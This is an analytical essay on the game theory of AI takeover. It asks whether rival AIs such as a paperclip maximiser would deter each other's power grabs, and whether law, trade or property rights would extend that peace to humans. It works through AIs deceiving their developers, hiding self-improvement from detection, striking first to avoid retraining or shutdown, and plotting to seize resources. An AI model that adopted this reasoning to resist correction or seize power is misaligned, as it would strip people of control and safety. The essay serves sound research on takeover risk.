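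However, F is the chance that Clippy's own grab succeeds, while G depends on what the other nine AIs do. Setting G equal to s is right if Clippy expects exactly one of them to attempt a grab. Even then, the calculation slightly understates the value of cooperating, because a defeated AI's tenth becomes available to the others. If the nine survivors divide it equally, Clippy gets a ninth of everything rather than a tenth, and the break-even point falls to exactly 90%.

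### The number of AIs

If all the others cooperate, G is 1. Among n AIs with equal shares, Clippy then gets 1/n by cooperating, so it does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting if F is at most 1/n, meaning the stopping rate is at least 1 − 1/n. If this holds for every AI, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Number of AIs | Share of each | Stopping rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
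| 5 | 20% | 80% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

A hundred AIs may be better than ten at stopping a defector, but each has only a hundredth of the total to lose, instead of a tenth. Adding AIs therefore makes peace less stable unless the larger group cuts the chance of a successful grab from 10% to 1%.

A general rule about deterrence between states gives the same result. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models an attacker facing a coalition whose institutions settle in advance how it decides whether to retaliate. If the attacker gains B when the coalition does not retaliate and loses C when it does, attacking is worthwhile when the chance of retaliation is below B/(B + C). Clippy would gain nine tenths or lose one tenth, so the threshold is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. A coalition of states can lower the threshold by acquiring weapons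 that raise C. Once Clippy's rivals can destroy it, they can raise C further only by giving it a larger share.

Suppose Clippy improves itself until its chance of a successful grab is 20%. The others could restore peace by letting it have a fifth of everything, which would leave each of them with about 8.9% instead of 10%. The share they must give up grows quickly as Clippy's chances improve. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper that proposes paying AIs not to rebel against humans, considers a paperclip-making AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe. An AI with that much might soon be able to seize the rest, and it might not believe the offer. Clippy would not have to trust its rivals as much, since it already controls a tenth of the computers, but it would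 still have to trust them to let it have its promised tenth of the stars.

Before Reay, Shulman (2010) used similar reasoning in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. He argued that an AI that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of doing so has less reason to fight, because it might fail and cooperation may offer more. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares an AI's best "rogue" option with its best peaceful one. He observes that much of the classic literature on AI takeover assumes an AI so far ahead that it could easily take over by many routes. Such an AI can ignore the consequences of failure, so it has reason to take over as long as it prefers ruling the world to its best alternative. In Reay's terms, F is close to 1, so the promise of a tenth is not enough to make the AI cooperate.

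### What each AI expects of the others

The 1/n rule assumes that Clippy expects the other AIs to cooperate. If it instead expects all nine to attack, cooperating may be worth nothing, because the AIs that might have stopped a defector will be busy with their own attacks, and whichever of them wins will take Clippy's tenth too. Attacking gives Clippy some chance of winning. If every AI expects the others to attack, each does best by attacking, so an attack by all of them is also an equilibrium.

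If the stopping rate is above 90%, ten AIs therefore have two equilibria, one peaceful and one violent. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, each player wants to cooperate if it is confident enough that the others will.

How confident Clippy must be that the others will cooperate depends on the stopping rate. Suppose a general war would destroy a fifth of the resources and leave one winner, with equal chances for all ten AIs. Each AI's expected share from the war is then 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08 of the original resources. Suppose also that Clippy expects the other nine either all to cooperate, with probability b, or all to attack. If Clippy cooperates, it gets 0.1 in the first case and nothing in the second, for an expected value of 0.1b. If it grabs, it gets F in the first case and 0.08 in the second, for an expected value of F × b + 0.08 × (1 − b). Cooperating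 is at least as good as grabbing if b is at least 0.08/(0.18 − F).

| Stopping rate | Confidence needed that the others will cooperate |
|---|---|
| 99% | 47% |
| 95% | 62% |
| 91% | 89% |
| 90% | 100% |

A stopping rate of 91% is enough to make peace an equilibrium, but at that rate, a rumour that lowered each AI's confidence in peace from 95% to 85% would start a war. At a stopping rate of 99%, peace would survive even if each AI thought war about as likely as not. AIs that wanted a lasting peace would therefore try to get well above the 1/n threshold.

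By the same calculation, a paperclip maximiser expects to lose little from a general war. It values a one-in-ten chance of everything as much as a guaranteed tenth of everything, which is what peace offers, so it expects to lose only the fifth that the fighting destroys. A human leader facing a nine-in-ten chance of death would normally be much more reluctant to fight.

An AI may also attack because it expects to become a target. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a single AI and a human authority that can shut it down, who know each other's incentives. If the AI would lose nothing by attempting a takeover, no peaceful equilibrium exists, because either the AI attacks or the humans foresee the attack and shut it down first. Ten AIs could get into the same position. If one AI's chance of success rose to 15% while its share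 stayed at a tenth, both that AI and the other nine would have reason to strike first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that deterrence would work at all in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly human-level abilities or better. In a nuclear standoff, a country that strikes first but fails to destroy its enemy's arsenal suffers retaliation. The more destructive the retaliation, the larger the prize must be to make a first strike worthwhile. In the paper's model of the AGI race, the winner dominates the loser so completely that the loser cannot retaliate, so waiting does not reduce the risk of catastrophe. This is a fair objection to applying Reay's argument while one developer or AI is pulling far ahead of the rest. The objection is weaker once several AIs of similar strength exist, because an AI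 that attacks then risks failing and losing its share, even if nobody could retaliate against a successful attack.

### Attitudes to risk

Clippy is risk-neutral because Reay defines it as maximising an expected total. A different maximiser might value each extra paperclip less than the one before. Suppose its utility is the square root of the number of paperclips, so that 100 times as many paperclips would be worth only 10 times as much. It would always want more, but a tenth of everything would be worth √0.1, or about 0.32, of what everything is worth. If the others cooperated, it would refuse to try to seize everything if its chance of success was about 32% or less.

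The same calculation works for other values. If a failed grab is worth nothing, an AI whose rivals cooperate will also cooperate as long as F is at most the value of its share divided by the value of everything.

| Utility | Value of a tenth, relative to everything | Stopping rate needed with 10 AIs | Stopping rate needed with 100 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of resources | 0.32 | 68% | 90% |
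| Proportional to resources | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |
| Square of resources | 0.01 | 99% | 99.99% |
| All or nothing | 0 | 100% | 100% |

An all-or-nothing AI might want to prevent any toothbrush from ever existing anywhere. A tenth of the universe is worthless to it if Toothy has another tenth, so it prefers any chance of total victory to peace. Its rivals cannot deter it by threatening to take its share, so they would have to contain or destroy it. An AI that expects its developer to delete it soon is just as hard to deter. Reay's phrase "some types" has to exclude both.

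Human history seems to support Reay's argument, but only weakly. A commenter under *Defect or Cooperate* pointed out that billions of people compete for resources and nobody has controlled much of the world for long. By the 1/n rule, however, a risk-neutral person with an average share would try to conquer the world if the chance of success exceeded about one in 7.5 billion. No police force could stop would-be conquerors that reliably, so something else must be restraining people. The commenter suggested short lives, physical fragility, a limited ability to improve oneself and the declining value of extra resources, and suspected that these mattered more than deterrence. Forethought also thinks risk aversion plausibly explains much of people's restraint.

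Forethought proposes training AIs to have this kind of caution. It recommends the utility function 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how cautious it is. With α at 0.01, a few hundred dollars bring the AI close to its maximum utility. If this AI had a 50% chance of seizing the universe, it would give up the attempt for a 51% chance of receiving $394. In Reay's game, it would value a tenth of everything almost as highly as the whole. The condition for cooperating would fall from G ≥ 10F to roughly G ≥ F, so the AI would cooperate whenever it was more likely to keep its share than to win a war.

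This would make peace much easier to sustain, but only if the training works at very high stakes. Developers can train an AI on gambles worth hundreds of dollars and test it on larger ones, but they cannot safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. Forethought reports early experiments in which caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. Caution also does not deter an AI that is almost certain to succeed at taking over.

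*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that training models on twelve risk-averse "constitutions", documents that describe the character an AI should have, also strengthened the models' preference for immediate rewards. This could undo some of the benefit of risk aversion for deterrence. An AI that is cautious about losing its share but cares little about the distant future may not value that share highly, since most of it lies in the distant future.

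### Patience

Clippy is extremely patient. It values a paperclip year in 2000 at 1.000001 times one in 2001, a discount factor of about 0.999999 a year. A delay of a thousand years therefore reduces the value of its plans by about 0.1%, and a delay of ten thousand years by about 1%. The discounting makes a large difference only over something like a million years. If cooperating for a thousand years raised Clippy's chance of reaching the stars from 90% to 91%, the delay would be well worth it.

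Patience therefore removes one reason for a grab, the wish to start making paperclips sooner, but it also lets Clippy wait for a better opportunity. Suppose its chance of success is 5% today and it expects that to reach 30% in two hundred years. Clippy would keep every agreement until then and then attack, since it loses only 0.02% by waiting. To deter Clippy, the others must keep its chance of success at or below 10% at every moment until escape. A commenter discussing *Risk-Averse AIs* had a similar worry about deals with humans, suggesting that cautious AIs might do nothing, or accept payments, until other AIs took over.

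Clippy loses little by waiting only if it is unlikely to be shut down during peace. In Saklakov's model, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 per step faces a 1% chance of shutdown at each step. Cooperating is then worth about 50 steps' reward, because the AI will probably not survive to collect much more. A successful takeover is worth 99 steps' reward, minus whatever the AI loses in the fight, so attacking is better if that loss is below about 49. The AI attacks because it is patient, since the risk of shutdown would matter little to it if it cared only about the next few steps.

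That result relies on Saklakov's simplifying assumption, which Reay does not make, that a takeover always succeeds. If a takeover could fail and leave the AI with nothing, even an attempt with no other downside would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above about 51%. The possibility of failure therefore restores much of the case for cooperation, but a steady danger during peacetime still weakens it.

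Clippy faces such a danger if there is some chance each year that another AI's grab succeeds. If that chance is 1% and escape takes fifty years, G falls to about 0.61, and Clippy will attack if F is above 6%. If escape takes two hundred years, G falls to about 0.13, and Clippy will attack if F is above 1.3%. Clippy could easily tolerate the delay itself, but would have good reason to fear that another AI's grab might succeed in the meantime.

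### What cooperation is worth

Reay calls his own calculation pessimistic because it assumes that anything one AI makes is useless or worse to the other nine, when many goals overlap. A toothbrush could also be a paperclip if its handle had a clip that fitted Clippy's definition. If Toothy made only toothbrushes like that, Clippy would benefit from two tenths of the universe instead of one. With the others cooperating, Clippy would then refuse a grab with up to a 20% chance of success, so the stopping rate would need to be only 80%. Toothy could likewise ask Clippy to add bristles to its paperclips so that they were useful to Toothy too.

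AIs with incompatible final goals can still share intermediate ones. All ten need energy, scientific knowledge and a way to leave Earth, and a launch system that serves one can serve the rest. If working together increased the total by half, Clippy's tenth would be worth 0.15 of what a lone winner could have, and the threshold for F would rise from 10% to 15%. The size of this effect depends on how much the rivals could do that a lone winner couldn't. An AI that could copy itself into every captured computer might do all the work alone, and then cooperating would add nothing.

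A commenter under *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* expected much less overlap. They guessed that an AI would see almost no value in its best peaceful alternative, because its goals would have practically nothing in common with those of humans. This objection is stronger for an AI that has to live under human control than for Clippy, which can make paperclips with its own tenth whatever the other AIs want. But if the other AIs' goals have nothing in common with Clippy's, that tenth is all it can gain from peace.

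Clippy gains even less from peace if the other AIs will not tolerate a paperclip maximiser. Reay imagines nine AIs, all friendly to humanity. Clippy expects to fool the humans, but the other AIs may one day demand its source code, discover its real values and destroy it. G is then low for Clippy even if nobody attempts a grab. If Clippy puts the chance of being exposed and destroyed at 60%, G is 0.4, and it will attack if F is above 4%. A stopping rate of 95% would deter Clippy if it felt safe, but is not enough here.

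The friendly AIs could respond by offering terms. In Reay's example, they let Clippy live and go on making paperclips if it accepts a change to its values that rules out harming humans. Suppose the friendly AIs were certain to honour the deal, and it left Clippy able to make nine tenths of the paperclips it could otherwise have made with its one-tenth share. Accepting would then be worth 9% of everything to Clippy, so it would prefer the deal to any fight it had less than a 9% chance of winning. Reay says only that Clippy "might well" accept. Clippy's own rules forbid it to alter its values, so its response could depend on whether letting others change them counts as altering them itself.

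### The banker's retirement

Reay compares Clippy to a banker at a hedge fund whose yearly bonus depends on how much the fund grows. The banker can follow the rules on risk and earn a steady 10% a year, or break them and earn 20%. If the chief executive finds out, the banker loses the job and all earlier bonuses. According to Reay, the choice depends on how likely the banker thinks it is that they will be caught before they retire, after which the money can no longer be taken back.

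The monitoring does not need to be very strict. Suppose the banker's savings grow at the same rate as the fund. Cheating then multiplies them by 1.2 each year instead of 1.1, and a yearly detection rate of 8.3% is enough to cancel the gain. A cheat who escaped detection for ten years would have about 2.4 times as much as an honest banker, but the chance of escaping for that long is only 42%. This assumes the banker is risk-neutral, like Clippy. According to Forethought, most hedge-fund traders are risk-averse about their own wealth, and funds design bonuses to make them bolder. Less monitoring should therefore be enough to deter most real bankers.

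Reay applies the same reasoning to an AI that secretly increases its intelligence by 20% in each period while the other nine manage 10%. If power grows in step with intelligence, the cheating AI needs 26 periods to become as powerful as the others combined. Suppose it is certain to win at that point. If the others have an 8.5% chance of catching and destroying it in each period, its chance of lasting that long is about 10%, which is the break-even point for ten AIs. Over a slow power grab, a small chance of detection in each period adds up to a 90% chance of stopping it. If an AI could overtake the rest in two periods, the others would need about a 68% chance of catching it in each period to reach the same total.

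Just as the banker stops fearing the loss of everything at retirement, Clippy may stop fearing the other AIs once it can leave Earth and get beyond their reach. Until then, all ten AIs have a reason to protect the common project, but that reason is weaker for any AI that expects to get away long before the rest.

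## The case that law among AIs would also protect humans

Rival AIs could stop one another from seizing everything and still take all that humans own. Several writers nevertheless expect peace among AIs to extend to humans, even if no AI values human lives. They reason that AIs need law to protect them from one another, and that suspending it for a weak group such as humans would endanger every AI.

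### Retirees in a foreign country

The economist Robin Hanson made this argument in 2009 in *Prefer Law to Values*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He had recently attended a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, and he thought they had missed the larger point. He argued that people who had to leave their country would look for one where they could get paid for their skills, buy what they wanted cheaply and expect little theft or violence. They would not choose it by how its citizens answered a survey about values.

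Hanson wrote that while robots are not much more capable than humans, humans should want them to be capable and law-abiding, because such robots make good partners. Once robots far surpass humans, people will be more like pensioners choosing a country to retire to. They will have little work to sell, so they will depend on the robots to respect their property, as pensioners depend on the locals. Hanson expects the robot economy to be so rich that human savings could still buy a comfortable life.

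He adds the condition that robots keep the peace with humans by the same law they use among themselves. Pensioners abroad already benefit from a similar arrangement. The courts that protect their savings also protect everyone else's, so nobody can abolish those courts to rob pensioners without removing everyone else's protection too. If human property depended on separate courts, robots could close them without harming themselves.

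Hanson's argument applies even to robots that do not value obeying the law. A robot that cares only about paperclips will obey a law if breaking it would lose it more paperclips than it gained. One commenter objected that engineers who could make robots value obeying the law could also give them other values, such as non-violence. That objection would hold if engineers had to build obedience in.

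Other commenters feared that robots would exterminate humans. Hanson answered them the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, on Overcoming Bias. He pointed out that working people could rob and kill today's retirees but don't. Organising this is difficult, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. The first robbery would also make the next one easier to organise, giving each robber more reason to fear being robbed next. Hanson quoted his 1994 essay on "uploads", in which he imagined short people rising up one night to kill all the tall ones. Short people have reason not to do this because they know that blond people might be killed the next week.

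Fear of being robbed next would have less effect on a paperclip maximiser such as Clippy than on a person. Clippy is risk-neutral, so it would accept a one-in-ten chance of losing everything if its expected share of the loot made up for it. Disorder would still matter to Clippy, because AIs that fear robbery waste resources on defences and stop building factories that others might take. If humans own 5% of everything and the AIs divide that share equally, robbing them is a mistake for Clippy only if the disorder that follows destroys more than 5% of all resources. The threshold equals the humans' share, so fear of disorder protects humans least while they still own most of the world and more as their share shrinks.

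### How the law keeps its majority

Retirees are safe only while the most powerful agents keep supporting the law. A single AI dealing with a single human would face no such law. It would rob the human whenever the human's property was worth more to it than the resources needed to steal it plus whatever it could gain by leaving the human alone.

The incentives are different when there are many agents and none is stronger than all the rest combined. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants until a stronger one forms. The fighting makes the group poorer overall, but whichever coalition is on top gains by plundering. Law ends this if everyone commits in advance to side with whoever is attacked, because an attacker must then beat the majority as well as its victim. This arrangement resembles Reay's punishing group, except that it protects victims who could never help defend anyone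 else, so it could protect humans.

A majority of AIs might still agree to exclude humans from the law's protection. But one AI would first have to start recruiting others, before there was any sign that a majority would join. Each AI that heard of the plot could expect punishment for joining it, or even for keeping quiet, and could avoid punishment by reporting it. Suppose 100 AIs are equally powerful and a plotter needs 50 allies. If each AI it approaches has a 5% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that none of the 50 reports it is about 8%. With only three AIs, the plotter needs one ally, and its chance of avoiding a report rises to 95%. Adding AIs therefore makes conspiracy harder, although by the 1/n rule it also makes a lone grab harder to deter.

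A successful plot would also make AIs more willing to join the next one, because they would have seen a majority form and get away with robbery. AIs that could end up in a later minority therefore have reason to refuse to join the first plot, and the few that are sure of always being in the majority cannot form one by themselves. Researchers can test this reasoning with formal models of which coalitions hold together.

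None of this requires sympathy, but it is hard to tell from human history how well it works without sympathy. People do not rob the left-handed, for example, but few would want to anyway. Groups that the majority dislikes, such as criminals, some foreigners and hated minorities, provide a better test. Majorities often treat these groups badly and take their property under the guise of justice, but usually seem to do less to them than they could without law. This is weak evidence, and a commenter on Overcoming Bias doubted that genocide is as rare as Hanson's argument implies.

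How power is divided among the AIs matters more than how much power humans have. An AI stronger than everyone else combined needs no allies to overpower them, and three AIs that together match everyone else need very few. If hundreds of AIs have similar power, humans can be almost powerless and still be safe, as long as most of those AIs uphold the law.

A sharp line between humans and machines would undermine both protections. If every AI already expects the others to side with the machines, no AI has to recruit others, so there is no plot to report. Robbing humans would also set a weaker precedent if no equally obvious line divided the machines, because they could treat it as a special case and not go on to rob each other. Game theorists call an option that stands out like this a focal point. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a peace among AIs to leave humans out, and a focal point is one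 way that could happen.

Hanson's remedy is to make the line between humans and AIs matter less. The philosopher David Chalmers had written that humans could not expect to survive in the long run under an AI that valued science but was neutral about human existence. Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Seek Peace, Not Values* that people keep the peace with strangers through trade, contracts, law and treaties, which depend far more on making commitments and monitoring behaviour than on sharing values. He wanted humans and robots to live intermingled, so that many natural alliances would include both, and to use the same institutions, with as few formal differences as possible. A wide range of robots and human–machine hybrids would blur the line further. An AI that looks for the difference will still find it, so intermingling protects humans mainly by giving some AIs more to lose than to gain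 from an attack on their human partners.

### Why humans and AIs might fight under present law

Hanson's law covers robots as well as humans. Present law treats AI systems as property, and the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that this makes war between humans and capable AIs likely. They consider AIs that have goals at least somewhat different from those of humans, can anticipate what others will do, and would have some chance of winning a fight but no certainty. Humans could switch off a weaker AI, and a much stronger one would have nothing to fear from them.

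A company that owns such an AI loses money whenever the AI pursues its own goals, so it will want to retrain or replace it. If the AI resists, the law and the police will support the company. Retraining or deletion would prevent the AI from achieving its goals, so it has reason to attack first, and hard enough that humans cannot recover and retaliate. Humans who foresee this have the same reason to attack the AI. In the table, the first figure is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

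| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore the humans | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

These are the payoffs of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma multiplied by a thousand, so each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does. Shutting an AI down or retraining it counts as a human attack. Threatening AIs with legal penalties would not help, because an AI that already expects humans to shut it down has nothing more to lose.

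Granting AIs a right not to be deleted would give them something to lose, but it would keep humans safe only as long as humans exploited the AIs. Humans could still make the AIs work for them, but would have to treat them somewhat better. Suppose the AIs then get 1,500 from obeying and humans get 3,500. Obeying is better for the AIs than a war, which would get them 1,000. But if humans became kinder and let the AIs pursue their own goals, the AIs would get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by not attacking.

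The arrangement also depends on the exact payoffs. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AIs more than the 1,000 that the AIs would get from war and still keep more than the 3,000 that humans get by leaving the AIs alone. AIs would have reason to doubt the promise too, because everything the right gives them comes at humans' expense.

### Trade as a deterrent

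Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. Without enforcement, each bargain is a small prisoner's dilemma. A buyer who pays gets a payoff of 3, and one who takes the goods without paying gets 5. If the seller can sue, damages and legal costs reduce the cheating buyer's payoff to 2, so both sides do better by keeping the bargain.

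In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan asked whether reputation could do the same job, as it does in many small purchases where going to court would cost more than the goods. Salib agreed that reputation matters a lot, but said it works best in small communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly. Reputation also cannot protect an AI's earnings from its owner, who under present law could empty the AI's account at will.

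A bargain gains each side only 3, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack, but the two sides can trade again the next day, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 bargains, each has gained more than 5,000. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would in general only raise the number of bargains required. That is true only for very patient players. An endless series of bargains is worth 3/(1 − d), where d is the discount factor, and this reaches 5,000 only if d is at least 0.9994. Below that, no number of bargains is enough. Past gains do not make an attack less attractive if the attacker can keep them, because it then compares the attack only with future trade. Clippy is patient enough to meet the 0.9994 threshold if trade is likely to continue.

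If trade is valuable enough, humans and AIs are in an assurance game like the one Reay's ten AIs face when the stopping rate is above 90%. Mutual trade and mutual attack are both equilibria. If continued trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice for a side that is at least 50% confident the other will trade too. If it is worth 24,000, 5% confidence is enough. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs rights would help even if it changed nobody's payoffs, because it would show AIs that humans intended to trade.

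In this model, courts deter cheating on individual bargains by punishing it, but they cannot deter an attack that would destroy them. Only the loss of future trade can deter such an attack. If peace without trade is still worth 3,000 to each side, as in the first table, trade has to add at least 2,000 to match the 5,000 from attacking, which takes 667 bargains. The loss of trade can protect humans even from an AI whose attack is certain to succeed, if that AI would lose more in trade than it could seize. In Reay's game, such an AI has no reason to hold back.

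The prospect of defeat still matters because it makes attacking less valuable. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that.

Owning property would also make smaller punishments possible. A court could fine an AI that has money or bar it from some kinds of business, matching the penalty to the offence. Salib and Goldstein want penalties for AIs that improve themselves without human oversight, or that invest in weapons or political influence. Because such acts may do no immediate harm, the penalty would depend on how far they helped the AI become too powerful to govern. These penalties address an obvious danger in the proposal, that an AI could use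 its rights to grow rich, keep the peace while it did so, and attack once it no longer needed or feared humans.

They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. This evidence supports the general mechanism, but the people studied had many reasons besides profit to avoid violence, while a paperclip maximiser would have only profit.

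Salib and Goldstein treat all humans as one player and all AIs as another, so there is no third party to help either side. Hanson's argument relies on AIs protecting humans because they fear one another, so it fails without rival AIs. Salib and Goldstein's argument could still apply to a single AI that gained enough from trading with humans and was unsure of winning a fight.

### If human work loses its value

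Trade cannot deter AIs if humans have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein think it likely that AIs will eventually do every economically valuable task more efficiently than humans. Humans may keep an edge in some tasks, such as delicate manual work, for longer than many expect. AIs might also buy land or materials from humans, but only until they had bought everything worth having.

Their main reply relies on comparative advantage, the ability to do a task while giving up less than someone else would. They describe a lawyer who charges clients $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300 instead. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to find prime numbers might pay humans to look after its servers, even if its own robots could do the job better, because this would free computing power for finding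 primes.

An AI can copy itself, so it would run short of chips or energy before it ran short of time. If chips are scarce, humans are useful because they can do some of the work without chips. But if energy is scarce, humans use energy that the AI needs. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let humans starve. They suggest that a very capable AI might end the shortage by building fusion reactors. But energy would become scarce again if the AI built chips faster than reactors.

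Comparative advantage also proves less than Salib and Goldstein need. It shows that both sides can gain from some trade, but not that humans could live on what AIs would pay them. Overcoming Bias gives the precedent of horses, most of which could not earn enough to cover their keep once cars replaced them. Comparative advantage also doesn't show that trading with humans is better for AIs than robbing them. An AI could benefit from a human mechanic's work and still gain more by taking the land that grows the mechanic's food.

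Cooperation could collapse long before human labour became worthless if both sides knew the day that would happen. Once only 1,666 bargains remained, they would be worth 4,998 in total to an AI, which would rather attack for 5,000. Both sides can foresee this, so by backward induction they would never trade at all. An uncertain end date is safer, but the date becomes easier to predict as AIs improve and human work loses value.

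Salib and Goldstein also propose a deterrent that would not depend on human work. Humans could build a system that automatically crippled the production of advanced chips if AIs tried to take over. AIs would lose something they badly needed, while humans could manage with ordinary computers. This is deterrence by punishment again, but automating it would solve a familiar problem with such threats, that someone must decide to carry them out. The system would have to survive the attack, though, and an AI with a large enough stock of chips might accept the loss.

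### Property rights and mutual accountability

Retirees live on their savings, so Hanson's argument does not depend on human labour staying valuable. *The case for AI property rights*, by the blogger guive, develops this argument using the example of Alaska, which holds about $1 trillion in wealth, not counting federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could win the war that followed. The essay argues that they do not do this partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because nobody's property would be safe afterwards. It compares such a seizure with events in Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops, and the economy collapsed.

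An AI could suffer from such a collapse even if its own property were safe, because others would stop working and investing, and there would be little left to buy. Such waste could deter a risk-neutral maximiser from rebelling. A paperclip maximiser with property rights could work, invest and spend its income on paperclips. It might prefer to own everything, but if there were many AIs and none could win alone, rebellion would put its existing income at risk.

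Unlike Salib and Goldstein's argument, this one does not require AIs to want to buy human labour. If AIs could keep their wages, a company would also have more reason to give them suitable values, because it would recover its training costs only from AIs willing to repay them.

The argument fails if AIs can agree on a different rule about whose property is safe, and guive considers several:

- Only the property of a single dominant AI is safe. This could happen if one AI improved itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind, which the essay gives a 5–10% chance.
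- Only agents with superhuman skill at coordination have secure property. The essay replies that even rational AIs would struggle to verify one another's strength and promises. It adds that unequal skill need not lead to robbery, since Amazon coordinates far better than a man selling ice cream on a beach and does not seize his stock.
- Only AIs can own property. The essay doubts that AIs would unite along this line instead of forming mixed alliances with humans, unless humans made the line important by denying AIs rights. Slave revolts, it notes, have led to massacres of free people.

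The last case raises a difficulty for Salib and Goldstein, who would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, reproduce freely or keep their affairs fully private, and would place special duties on them. These restrictions make it harder for an AI to become too strong to punish, but they also make the law distinguish between humans and AIs, which Hanson wanted to avoid. An overwhelmingly strong AI seems the greater danger, because no law could restrain it, whereas a legal distinction only makes it easier for AIs to combine against humans. Removing the restrictions would therefore be a poor way to make the legal distinction less sharp.

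The novelist David Brin (2026), in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, emphasizes rivalry more than legal rights. He wants AIs to be diverse enough to hold one another accountable, with humans taking part as far as they can. He argues that markets, democracy, science, courts and sports all use regulated competition to expose errors, and that this is the only method that has ever restrained powerful people. He hopes AIs will choose to maintain societies that work this way because they see how much more productive such societies have been than hierarchies.

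Brin recognises that competition breaks down without regulation, and that AIs may find it hard to stay separate enough to compete sincerely. He also admits that an AI which already dominates the others would find rivals inconvenient. The greater productivity of a competitive world may not persuade that AI to accept them. If it valued resources in proportion to their amount, it would prefer owning a tenth of a competitive world to owning everything only if competition made the world more than ten times as rich.

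## The case that AIs would keep the peace and leave humans out

Law among AIs would protect humans only if it covered them, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect that it would not. They explain why in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies their 2025 book. They are unsure whether several AIs of similar strength will ever exist, since one might pull ahead and dominate the rest. But they think that even if several did exist and agreed to respect one another's property, humans would probably lose theirs.

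### Property rules that omit humans

Two AIs could agree that neither will touch the other's factories without first negotiating a trade. Each has reason to agree because the other could fight back and has something useful to offer. Neither reason applies to humans if AIs are so much faster that people seem like statues to them. Both AIs would give up a great deal by recognising humans as the owners of most of the Earth, and would lose little by refusing. Yudkowsky had already claimed in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that if there were twenty superintelligences with different goals, the obvious equilibrium would be for them to cooperate with one another but not with humanity.

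Hanson expected that other AIs would be alarmed if one AI robbed humans, since any of them might be next. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with the example of a farmer who takes eggs from a hen in his barn. People who see him do it don't conclude that he is a thief, and AIs could likewise respect one another's property without respecting humans' property.

The analogy assumes that everyone already agrees on who may be robbed and who may not. The farmer's neighbours have known egg-eaters all their lives and seen them keep their contracts with people. AIs that had spent years under laws covering humans would have no such experience when one of them first broke those laws to rob humans, so they would need some other assurance that it would rob only humans. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could get this assurance by inspecting one another's minds. If that is impossible, AIs would have to judge one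 another by their conduct, and a broken promise to humans would be a worrying sign of how an AI might treat other AIs.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose founders give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions. The mice choose by running across a board marked with the options. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that humans would soon hold almost all the power, although nobody could say on what day or under what new constitution. They expect the same of a world in which humans nominally own nearly everything but AIs do the thinking.

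This example assumes that the owners cannot notice or punish a violation and have nobody to act for them. An infant heir cannot notice or punish theft either, but trustees and courts usually keep the estate safe for years, because people care about children and other owners rely on the same courts. By contrast, nobody's fortune depends on the property rights of mice. Whether humans would be more like the heir or the mice depends on how far AIs share institutions with humans, as Hanson wanted, and on whether any powerful AI cares what happens to humans.

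### Agreements between programs

AIs may also be able to make agreements in ways that humans cannot, such as by reading each other's code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how this can sustain cooperation in a game played only once. Each player submits a program instead of a move, and a shared computer runs both programs, each of which can read the other's text. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise.

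The table shows what happens in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 if each player can submit this matching program or one of two simpler ones.

| | B matches | B always defects | B always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A matches | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| A always defects | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| A always cooperates | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

If both players submit the matching program, each gets 3. A player that submits anything else makes the texts differ, so its opponent defects and it gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even without a later round. A defector is punished as it defects, because its opponent's program reads its code before either player moves. This could matter a great deal for a grab, which the victims cannot punish afterwards. It is also an equilibrium for both players to always defect, but in this table a player never does worse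 by matching than by always defecting.

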